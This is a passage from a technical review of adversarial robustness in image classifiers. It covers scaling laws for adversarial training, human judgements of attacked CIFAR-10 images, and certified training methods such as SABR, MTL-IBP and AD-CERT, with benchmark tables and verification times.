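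The 1.1-point gap cannot be attributed to adversarial training alone, because the ordinary network has 28 layers and was trained without generated images, while the robust one has 94 layers and was trained on 300 million of them. A fair test would train the 94-layer network on the same images without attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary networks, found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of that design.

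The gap is larger when measured against other baselines. The 28-layer network scored 96.0% when it was introduced, and ordinary training with the 500,000 photographs reached 96.4%. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison scores 99.50%. For 41 robust CIFAR-10 networks, Bunzel could find the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network of the same design. The robust versions averaged 7.9 points less, with a smallest gap of 2.2 points. The average gap was 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255.

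The copy of the leaderboard saved in April 2026 had no entries from after 2024. Bunzel's ranking puts a different network, MeanSparse, first at 75.28%. MeanSparse adds a filtering step to the network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. But an attack that used a smooth substitute for the step's gradient, the same method that broke thermometer encoding, lowered MeanSparse's accuracy to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's score.

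The vision transformer is a stronger alternative. Wu and colleagues trained a larger version, with 302 million weights, that reached 95.76% on unaltered images and 74.97% under AutoAttack, using only the 50 million generated images from 2023. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of RobustBench's ordinary network. Much of the gain came from longer training, since its robust accuracy was 72.17% after a fifth of the training. RobustBench had not listed it by April 2026, and the 74.97% comes from AutoAttack alone, without an attack designed for this network.

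### How much more computing would help

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied their size, loss, attack steps and training length, with and without a million generated images. They divided the range of computation into 19 intervals, took the best network in each and fitted

accuracy = 50.86 × (computation)^0.01.

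With this exponent, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise it from 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times the computation. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that extra computation helps adversarial training much less than ordinary training. For ordinary training, they relied on earlier studies instead of fitting their own curve.

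Debenedetti and colleagues' conclusion is sound for the recipes they tested, but their curve predicts future accuracy poorly. An exponent printed as 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, and at 0.015 the factor of five million shrinks to about 30,000. Their best network reached 60.14%, and their reproduction of a published recipe reached 59.92%, below the reported 63.58%. Networks trained on better generated images had already passed 70% by then. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that accuracy grew faster with computation when they added generated images.

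Bartoldson and colleagues included the amount and quality of data in their law. They carried out 238 training runs, which took more than 10²² arithmetic operations in total, with networks of 6 million to 316 million weights and images from seven generator settings. For a network with N weights that trains on D images, one of their three fits gives the loss on attacked test images as

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 (1 + FID)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 (1 + FID)^0.16.

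The loss L is the TRADES loss, measured under 40-step PGD. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. Neither change can reduce the third term, but better images can. A separate linear fit converts the loss to an accuracy of 1.2575 − 0.7496L.

For the top network, with 366 million weights, 500 million images and an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.075 and 0.56. Their sum, 0.695, corresponds to an accuracy of 73.6%, close to the measured 73.71%. (Accuracy under this PGD attack is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack.) Most of the loss comes from the third term, the floor. Ten times the weights and ten times the images would take a hundred times the computation and raise accuracy to about 78%. With unlimited weights and images, the formula gives at most 84%. Raising that limit to 90% would require perfect images,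 with an FID of zero.

The law indicated that the best 2023 network was too large for the number of images it had trained on, and that size and data should grow at about the same rate. Bartoldson and colleagues used this to match the 2023 result with 20% less computation. With as much computation as the 2023 network had used, a network of 79 million weights reached 71.59%, beating the 2023 network of 267 million.

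In their longer projection, reaching human performance, which they estimate at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. That would occupy 25,000 leading graphics processors for about 3,000 years and is some 700 million times the computation used for the top network.

This figure depends on strong assumptions. No run behind the formula used more than about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the curve would have to hold over nearly ten further powers of ten. The figure also assumes perfect generated images, without which the formula never reaches 90%. Predictions also depend on the form of the curve. At 10²⁵ operations and with realistic images, the three fits predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, or accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%, and the most optimistic fit is the one without a floor.

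The law also describes only one family of networks and one training recipe. It would predict at most 73% for the larger vision transformer, about two points less than Wu and colleagues measured. The projection is best read as an argument against simply enlarging the 2024 method. Bartoldson and colleagues use it this way when they call for more efficient training and better designs.

### Attacked images that no longer show their label

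A ceiling below 100% could be a quirk of the fit, or it could exist because some attacked images are impossible to classify correctly. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their top network. Three team members and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. The three people then classified the originals.

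The people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. One horse, for example, looked like a dog after the attack. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

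This is surprising at a radius of 8/255, which researchers chose because people were supposed to hardly notice the change. It is consistent with the finding by Yang and colleagues that images of different classes lie much further apart than this radius. They measured the distance to the nearest real photograph of another class, and an altered horse can look like a dog without matching any photograph of one. Training against the attack probably contributes to the effect. Faint, meaningless patterns can fool an ordinary network, but an attack on a robust one has to change features that people also use.

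Leaving out the invalid images raises the top network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. The network's score was bound to rise, because the team looked for invalid images only among its errors. The human figures are rough, since they come from three people who knew the dataset well. They also do not measure how well people would handle perturbations designed to fool them, because the attack targeted the network. The close match between the human 90% and the formula's ceiling may be partly luck, because another of the three fits puts the ceiling at about 87%.

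To reach 100% robust accuracy at 8/255, a network would have to answer "horse" for a picture in which people see a dog. Adversarial training may already be teaching networks to give such answers, since Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker ten-step attack used in training could turn the same horse into something between a horse and a dog. They suggest removing such images from both training and the test, but they did not measure how common the images are in training or whether removing them would improve clean accuracy.

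## Combining attacks with proved bounds (2020 to 2026)

More data and larger networks raised accuracy under attack but did not make networks easier to prove robust. Training on computed bounds made proofs easier but lowered clean accuracy considerably. Since 2020, researchers have looked for training losses that fall between the loss on an attacked image, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the upper bound computed by interval bound propagation (IBP).

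### Attacks inside the network

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) moved the attack from the pixels to the hidden layers. In its method, COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training), a verifier encloses everything a hidden layer can produce in a convex region, and an attack searches this region for a point that would make the proof fail. Training starts with ordinary PGD on the pixels. It then freezes the first layer, encloses that layer's possible outputs and trains the remaining layers against attacks inside the region. It repeats this one layer at a time towards the output.

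The toy margin used earlier, 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) with x between −1 and 1, has a true minimum of 0.5, so an attack on x finds no error and training has little to correct. An attack inside the interval box for the two units sets both to 1, which no single x can do, and finds a margin of −0.5. If training against that point lowers the weight on each unit from 1 to 0.7, the smallest margin in the box becomes 0.1 and the proof succeeds. COLT uses a tighter shape than a box, so its attacks search fewer points that no input can produce.

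On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, COLT reached 78.4% clean accuracy and 60.5% certified accuracy, compared with 71.5% and 54.0% for the best concurrent method. Balunović and Vechev warn users of their code that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days.

COLT does not use IBP bounds. In a 2023 study of IBP, Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with COLT have much looser interval bounds than those trained with IBP, though still about ten times as tight as those trained with PGD. A network's robustness can therefore be proved without the near-exact interval bounds that lower IBP's clean accuracy so much.

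### A small box around an attacked image

Müller, Eckert and colleagues kept the attack on the pixels and shrank the region that training has to bound. Their method, SABR, which they introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), uses PGD to find a damaging image x′ and computes the IBP loss on a small box around it. If the box has radius τ, the attack searches only within ε − τ of the original image, so the box never reaches outside the ball. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) gives the loss as

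max L_IBP(x′, y, τ), over all x′ within ε − τ of x.

With τ = 0 this is adversarial training, and with τ = ε it is IBP training on the whole ball.

In the toy example, suppose τ = 0.1 and the attack ends at x = 0.9. The box then runs from 0.8 to 1, the first unit lies between 0.8 and 1, and the second is 0. The bound is 0.5, which is the true minimum. But if the attack stopped at x = 0, the box would run from −0.1 to 0.1 and the bound would be 1.3, far above the true minimum. SABR's loss is therefore usually more accurate than the IBP loss, but it is no longer a true upper bound.

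The best size for the box depends on the radius. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark that reimplements these methods in one library, used a box one tenth of the training radius on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and seven tenths at 8/255. At 2/255 it also scaled the output interval of every ReLU by 0.8, which further loosens the restriction on the weights.

SABR's published results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 were 79.24% clean accuracy and 62.84% certified accuracy, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% for an improved version of IBP from 2021. At 8/255 it reached 52.38% and 35.13%, compared with 48.94% and 34.97%, so nearly all the benefit was in clean accuracy.

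### Bounding one part of the network and attacking the other

TAPS, which Mao, Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits the network into two parts. IBP bounds the outputs of the first part, and PGD then searches within those bounds for the inputs to the second part that give the highest loss. TAPS resembles COLT, but it uses plain interval bounds and trains both parts together.

The box makes the loss too high because it contains impossible values, while the attack can make it too low by stopping early. These errors partly cancel in the toy example. If an attack on the hidden box stops with both units at 0.6, the margin is 0.3, which is closer to the true 0.5 than the −0.5 from intervals alone. The errors may not cancel as well on a real network.

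TAPS runs a separate attack for each class because a verifier must prove the margin over each class separately. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box instead of the whole ball. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, STAPS reached 64.21% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 61.27% for TAPS.

### Mixing the two losses

A simpler way to get a loss between the two bounds is to average them. In 2024 Alessandro De Palma and five colleagues described a general class of losses that lie between the bounds, which they called expressive losses. As De Palma restates the definition in his 2026 paper, a loss with a parameter α between 0 and 1 is expressive if it equals the attack loss at α = 0, equals the bound loss at α = 1, and rises continuously from one to the other as α increases.

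The simplest member of the family is MTL-IBP:

L = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_bound.

With an attack loss of 0.5, a bound loss of 5 and α = 0.1, the training loss is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95. Training lowers this loss by making the attacked image easier to classify, by tightening the bound, or by doing both.

Another member, CC-IBP, averages the margins before it computes the loss. Suppose there are two classes, the margin on the attacked image is 1, and IBP guarantees only that the margin is above −9. With α = 0.1, the averaged margin is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and its cross-entropy is 0.69. MTL-IBP would compute losses of 0.31 and 9.00 and average them to 1.18. At the same α, CC-IBP's loss is never higher than MTL-IBP's, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins, so CC-IBP penalizes a network with loose bounds less. Once tuned, the two methods perform about equally well.

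The best α varies as much as SABR's box size. In their benchmark, Mao and colleagues used 0.01 for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Even a weight of 1% can have a large effect, because the interval bounds of an attack-trained network are so loose that its bound loss can be enormous. If that loss were 500, the bound term would add 5 to the training loss, ten times the attack loss in the example above. The bound term shrinks as the bounds tighten, which leaves the network free to improve its accuracy.

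### Why the proofs remain valid

The training loss of 0.95 in the example does not guarantee robustness, because the true worst-case loss could be anywhere between 0.5 and 5. If it is 2, the network may misclassify some image in the ball. At 2/255, MTL-IBP also runs its attack on a ball of twice the radius, so even the attack loss is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss in the original ball.

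After training, a verifier produces the proof by computing its own bounds for the final weights, without using the training loss. A poor loss can therefore lead to a network that the verifier can prove robust on only a few images, but never to a false proof. The loss only has to guide training towards a network that is robust and whose robustness a verifier can prove.

Modern verifiers can handle much looser networks than IBP can. Melis and colleagues first discard images that the network misclassifies or AutoAttack can break. They try IBP on the rest, then two methods that bound ReLUs with straight lines, and finally branch and bound. Each step runs only on images that the previous one could not certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

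How much branch and bound adds depends on the radius. For the published MTL-IBP network at 2/255, it raised the share of test images proved robust from 51.35%, using bounds without splitting, to 63.24%. At 8/255 the share rose only from 34.64% to 35.44%. Branch and bound succeeds because these networks have few unstable units to split. Mao and colleagues estimated that 1.5% to 3.4% of the units in their MTL-IBP network are unstable at 2/255, compared with 1.0% to 1.3% after IBP training.

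### Learning from attack-trained teachers

Attack-trained networks are still more accurate than any of these, so in 2026 two groups used them as teachers in knowledge distillation, where a trained network (the teacher) guides another (the student) by supplying targets that carry more information than a single correct label. Both groups gave teacher and student the same seven-layer design and kept the teacher's weights fixed.

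De Palma (February 2026) trains the student to match the teacher's features, the values that enter its last layer. His method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss. For each feature, it moves the student's value on the attacked image a fraction α of the way towards its IBP lower limit, and separately towards its upper limit. It then takes the larger of the squared distances from these two points to the teacher's value on the unaltered image. The penalty is the sum of these larger distances over all features.

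Suppose the student's feature is 2 on the attacked image, with IBP limits of 0 and 6, and the teacher's is 2.5. With α = 0.1, the two points a tenth of the way from the student's feature to each limit are 1.8 and 2.4. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's feature to the farther point, 0.7² = 0.49. With α = 0, the penalty depends only on the attacked image and is 0.5² = 0.25. With α = 1, it uses the limits themselves and is 3.5² = 12.25, an upper bound on the squared difference anywhere in the ball. Raising α from 0 to 1 therefore moves the penalty from the attacked image's value to a proved bound, as it does for the CC-IBP loss.

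Melis and colleagues (June 2026) copy the teacher's class probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

(1 − α) · D(T(x), S(x′)) + α · L_bound,

where T(x) is the teacher's prediction for the unaltered image, S(x′) is the student's prediction for the attacked one, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term resembles the second term of TRADES, with the teacher's prediction in place of the network's own. PGD computes the attack against the student, and the teacher plays no part in the bounds.

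Melis and colleagues prove that the first term trains the student exactly as adversarial training with soft labels would. If the teacher gives "horse" 80% and "dog" 10%, the student's score for "horse" should exceed its score for "dog" by ln 8, about 2.1. With the hard label "horse", a larger lead always lowers the loss, so training never stops pushing the scores apart. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes training smoother.

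An experiment on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 removed the bound term to test what the student learns from the teacher alone. A student that copied the teacher on unaltered images reached 81.32% clean accuracy but only 0.52% under AutoAttack. A student that matched the same predictions on attacked images reached 77.08% and 41.64%, close to the teacher's 78.95% and 42.48%. The student gains robustness from the teacher's predictions only if it also trains on attacks.

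The groups disagree about how much the teacher's robustness matters. De Palma reports that it is essential for CC-Dist. When Melis and colleagues replaced AD-CERT's teacher with an ordinarily trained one, certified accuracy at 8/255 fell only from 35.85% to 35.37%. Soft labels may therefore account for much of AD-CERT's benefit.

Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with earlier methods, using published results for CC-Dist and results from the 2025 benchmark for the rest. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

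| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.87%; 98.26% | 98.54%; 93.80% | 67.49%; 55.99% | 48.51%; 35.28% | 26.77%; 19.82% |
| SABR | 99.08%; 98.40% | 98.66%; 93.68% | 77.86%; 63.61% | 52.71%; 35.34% | 30.58%; 20.96% |
| TAPS or STAPS | 99.16%; 98.52% | 98.56%; 93.95% | 77.05%; 64.21% | 49.96%; 35.25% | 30.63%; 22.31% |
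| MTL-IBP | 99.18%; 98.37% | 98.74%; 93.90% | 78.82%; 64.41% | 54.28%; 35.41% | 35.97%; 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | – | – | 81.55%; 64.60% | 55.13%; 35.52% | 43.78%; 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 99.25%; 98.53% | 98.85%; 93.98% | 79.21%; 65.08% | 53.69%; 35.84% | 40.06%; 28.19% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in every column, but it leads the next best method by at most half a percentage point. SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, does better at 8/255. CC-Dist has higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT wherever both have results, with a lead of 3.7 points on TinyImageNet.

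In a second comparison, Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist themselves, using AD-CERT's teacher and settings. CC-Dist then reached 59.80% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 65.20% for AD-CERT. De Palma had reported 64.60% for CC-Dist, and Melis and colleagues concede that further tuning might narrow its gap with AD-CERT, so the published figure is the fairer one to use.

### The price of a proof

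The teacher and student share a design, so comparing them shows what is lost in making a network provably robust. For every teacher, a verifier failed to prove robustness on any of the first ten images it tried.

| Images | ε | Teacher: unaltered | AutoAttack | Student: unaltered | AutoAttack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
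| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

On MNIST the student loses almost no accuracy compared with its teacher, and at 0.3 it is even more accurate under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 the loss is mostly in clean accuracy. At 8/255 the student loses almost 20 percentage points on unaltered images but only 5.3 under attack. The true loss under attack may be smaller, because a stronger attack could lower the teacher's accuracy below 41.99%, while the student's is proved to be at least 35.84%.

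A more robust teacher hardly improves the student's certified accuracy at this radius. Melis and colleagues tried four teachers, whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 35.93% to 42.55%, but their students' certified accuracy ranged only from 35.21% to 35.84%. The least robust teacher was trained with PGD for 240 epochs and the most robust with PGD for 30, which is consistent with robust overfitting.

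### Older methods after tuning

Researchers had usually copied the results of older methods from earlier papers, although training schedules, verifiers and time limits had changed since. For their benchmark, Mao and colleagues retrained eight methods on the same seven-layer network and tuned each one. They also corrected errors in how some programs handled batch normalisation. The next table shows how far the best newer method (SABR, TAPS, STAPS or MTL-IBP) led IBP in certified accuracy before and after this work.

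| Images | ε | Lead over IBP, published results | Lead over IBP, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.44 points | 0.26 points |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.52 points | 0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 10.39 points | 8.42 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.47 points | 0.13 points |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 8.22 points | 7.91 points |

The newer methods are clearly better at the small radii on colour images. At the large radii, most of their already small advantage disappears. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP improved from 93.10% to 93.80%. With the old settings, the new program gave 93.18%, so nearly all the gain came from tuning.

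The certified networks also fail on many of the same images. Mao and colleagues checked which MNIST digits a verifier could prove robust at 0.3 for six networks, each trained with a different method. The verifier could not prove 452 of the 10,000 digits robust for any of the six. If the failures had been independent, there would have been almost no such digits. Some images seem to be hard for every current method, which would explain why new losses gain so little there.

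### Whole trade-off curves

Every method here has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a comparison of single networks depends on which settings each group chose. Kaulen and colleagues (June 2026) compared whole trade-off curves instead. A network belongs on a method's curve if no other network trained with that method is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

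A program searched for these curves automatically. For each method and radius, it trained 300 networks, choosing new settings based on earlier results. To save time, it ranked the networks by what fast verifiers could prove, and only the best were then checked with branch and bound. The table gives the two ends of each curve on CIFAR-10, again with clean accuracy first.

| Training | 2/255, highest clean | 2/255, highest proved | 8/255, highest clean | 8/255, highest proved |
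|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.26%; 54.29% | 69.18%; 55.99% | 62.20%; 28.33% | 50.98%; 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 79.49%; 54.13% | 76.33%; 60.94% | 61.43%; 28.72% | 49.73%; 34.78% |
| SABR | 83.10%; 60.03% | 79.90%; 64.49% | 59.12%; 28.68% | 54.93%; 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 81.54%; 62.82% | 79.10%; 64.61% | 58.82%; 32.55% | 51.87%; 35.74% |

At 2/255, SABR gives the best clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP gives the best certified accuracy by a narrow margin. One SABR network between these two extremes has 81.96% clean accuracy and 64.11% certified accuracy, beating every previously published SABR result on both measures. CROWN-IBP, a method from 2019, gained the most from tuning. Its best certified accuracy in the 2025 benchmark had been 57.11%, with clean accuracy of 67.60%.

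At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined curve. IBP and CROWN-IBP are best for high clean accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy, but the differences are small. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% of images at this radius in 2018, and AD-CERT certified 35.84%, a gain of less than four points. Over the same period, certified accuracy at 2/255 rose by 15 points, from 50.02% to 65.08%.

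The older methods improved mainly because the search kept more weight on the ordinary loss. Training for the first IBP networks shifted gradually from the ordinary loss to the bound loss, but later researchers dropped this shift as unnecessary. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, the search restored it and often left well over half the weight on the ordinary loss at the end of training.

These results also qualify AD-CERT's lead. On TinyImageNet, tuned MTL-IBP reached 30.67% certified accuracy and 39.75% clean accuracy, compared with 28.19% and 40.06% for AD-CERT. On MNIST at 0.3, tuned IBP reached 94.00%, slightly above AD-CERT's 93.98%. The comparison by Melis and colleagues includes neither result. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT is still ahead of the tuned networks, by 0.47 points at 2/255 and 0.10 at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues found that repeated training runs with the same settings had a standard deviation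 of up to 0.5 points, so they disregard smaller differences.

### Tuning on the test images

Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings by performance on the test images, which they say is common in the field. This inflates the scores, because some settings are chosen for happening to suit those particular images. To check the effect, they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings, and used the test images only at the end. The resulting curves were strictly worse than those from tuning on test images in every case at 2/255 and in almost every case at 8/255.

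They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how often these methods can be expected to produce a proof for a new image. Setting images aside also leaves fewer for training, which may explain part of the drop. The proofs are still valid, since each holds for the image it covers.

### Training and verification times

IBP takes about twice as much computation per batch as ordinary training. SABR and MTL-IBP add an attack, so with M attack steps they take M + 2 times as much as ordinary training, only slightly more than PGD training. AD-CERT adds one forward pass through the teacher. TAPS is far slower because it attacks every class. With ten classes, eight attack steps and the network split into two parts that each take half the computation, TAPS takes 46 times as much computation as ordinary training, while SABR takes ten times as much.

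The attack can often use very few steps. AD-CERT uses a single step on MNIST at radius 0.3, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet. Mao and colleagues found that more steps usually lowered MTL-IBP's certified accuracy. Certified training leaves far fewer unstable units, so the loss surface has fewer bends. This may be why a single step is enough without the collapse seen in plain one-step adversarial training.

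Melis and colleagues give these times for AD-CERT on part of an A100 graphics processor. They exclude the training of the teacher.

| Images | ε | Training | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.3 hours | 13 minutes |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.1 hours | 15 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 7.4 hours | 73 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 4.4 hours | 10 hours |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 25 hours | 43 hours |

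In most rows, proving the network robust takes longer than training it. Verification is slowest at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, where branch and bound adds most to what faster methods can prove.

Comparing whole curves multiplies this work. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues spent 237 hours searching for settings and 1,311 hours verifying the selected networks, about 131 hours per network. Verification for SABR took 1,585 hours. When they cut the time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100, verification fell to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and 227 for SABR. Certified accuracy dropped slightly, but nearly the same networks stayed on the curves. The shorter limit is therefore enough for choosing between settings, and the longer one matters only for the final score.

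Shortening the search for settings hurt results more, but on TinyImageNet that search alone took 1,577 hours for MTL-IBP. Few research groups can run such comparisons. Kaulen and colleagues recommend training networks that fast verifiers can prove robust, instead of giving slow verifiers more time to certify a few more images.
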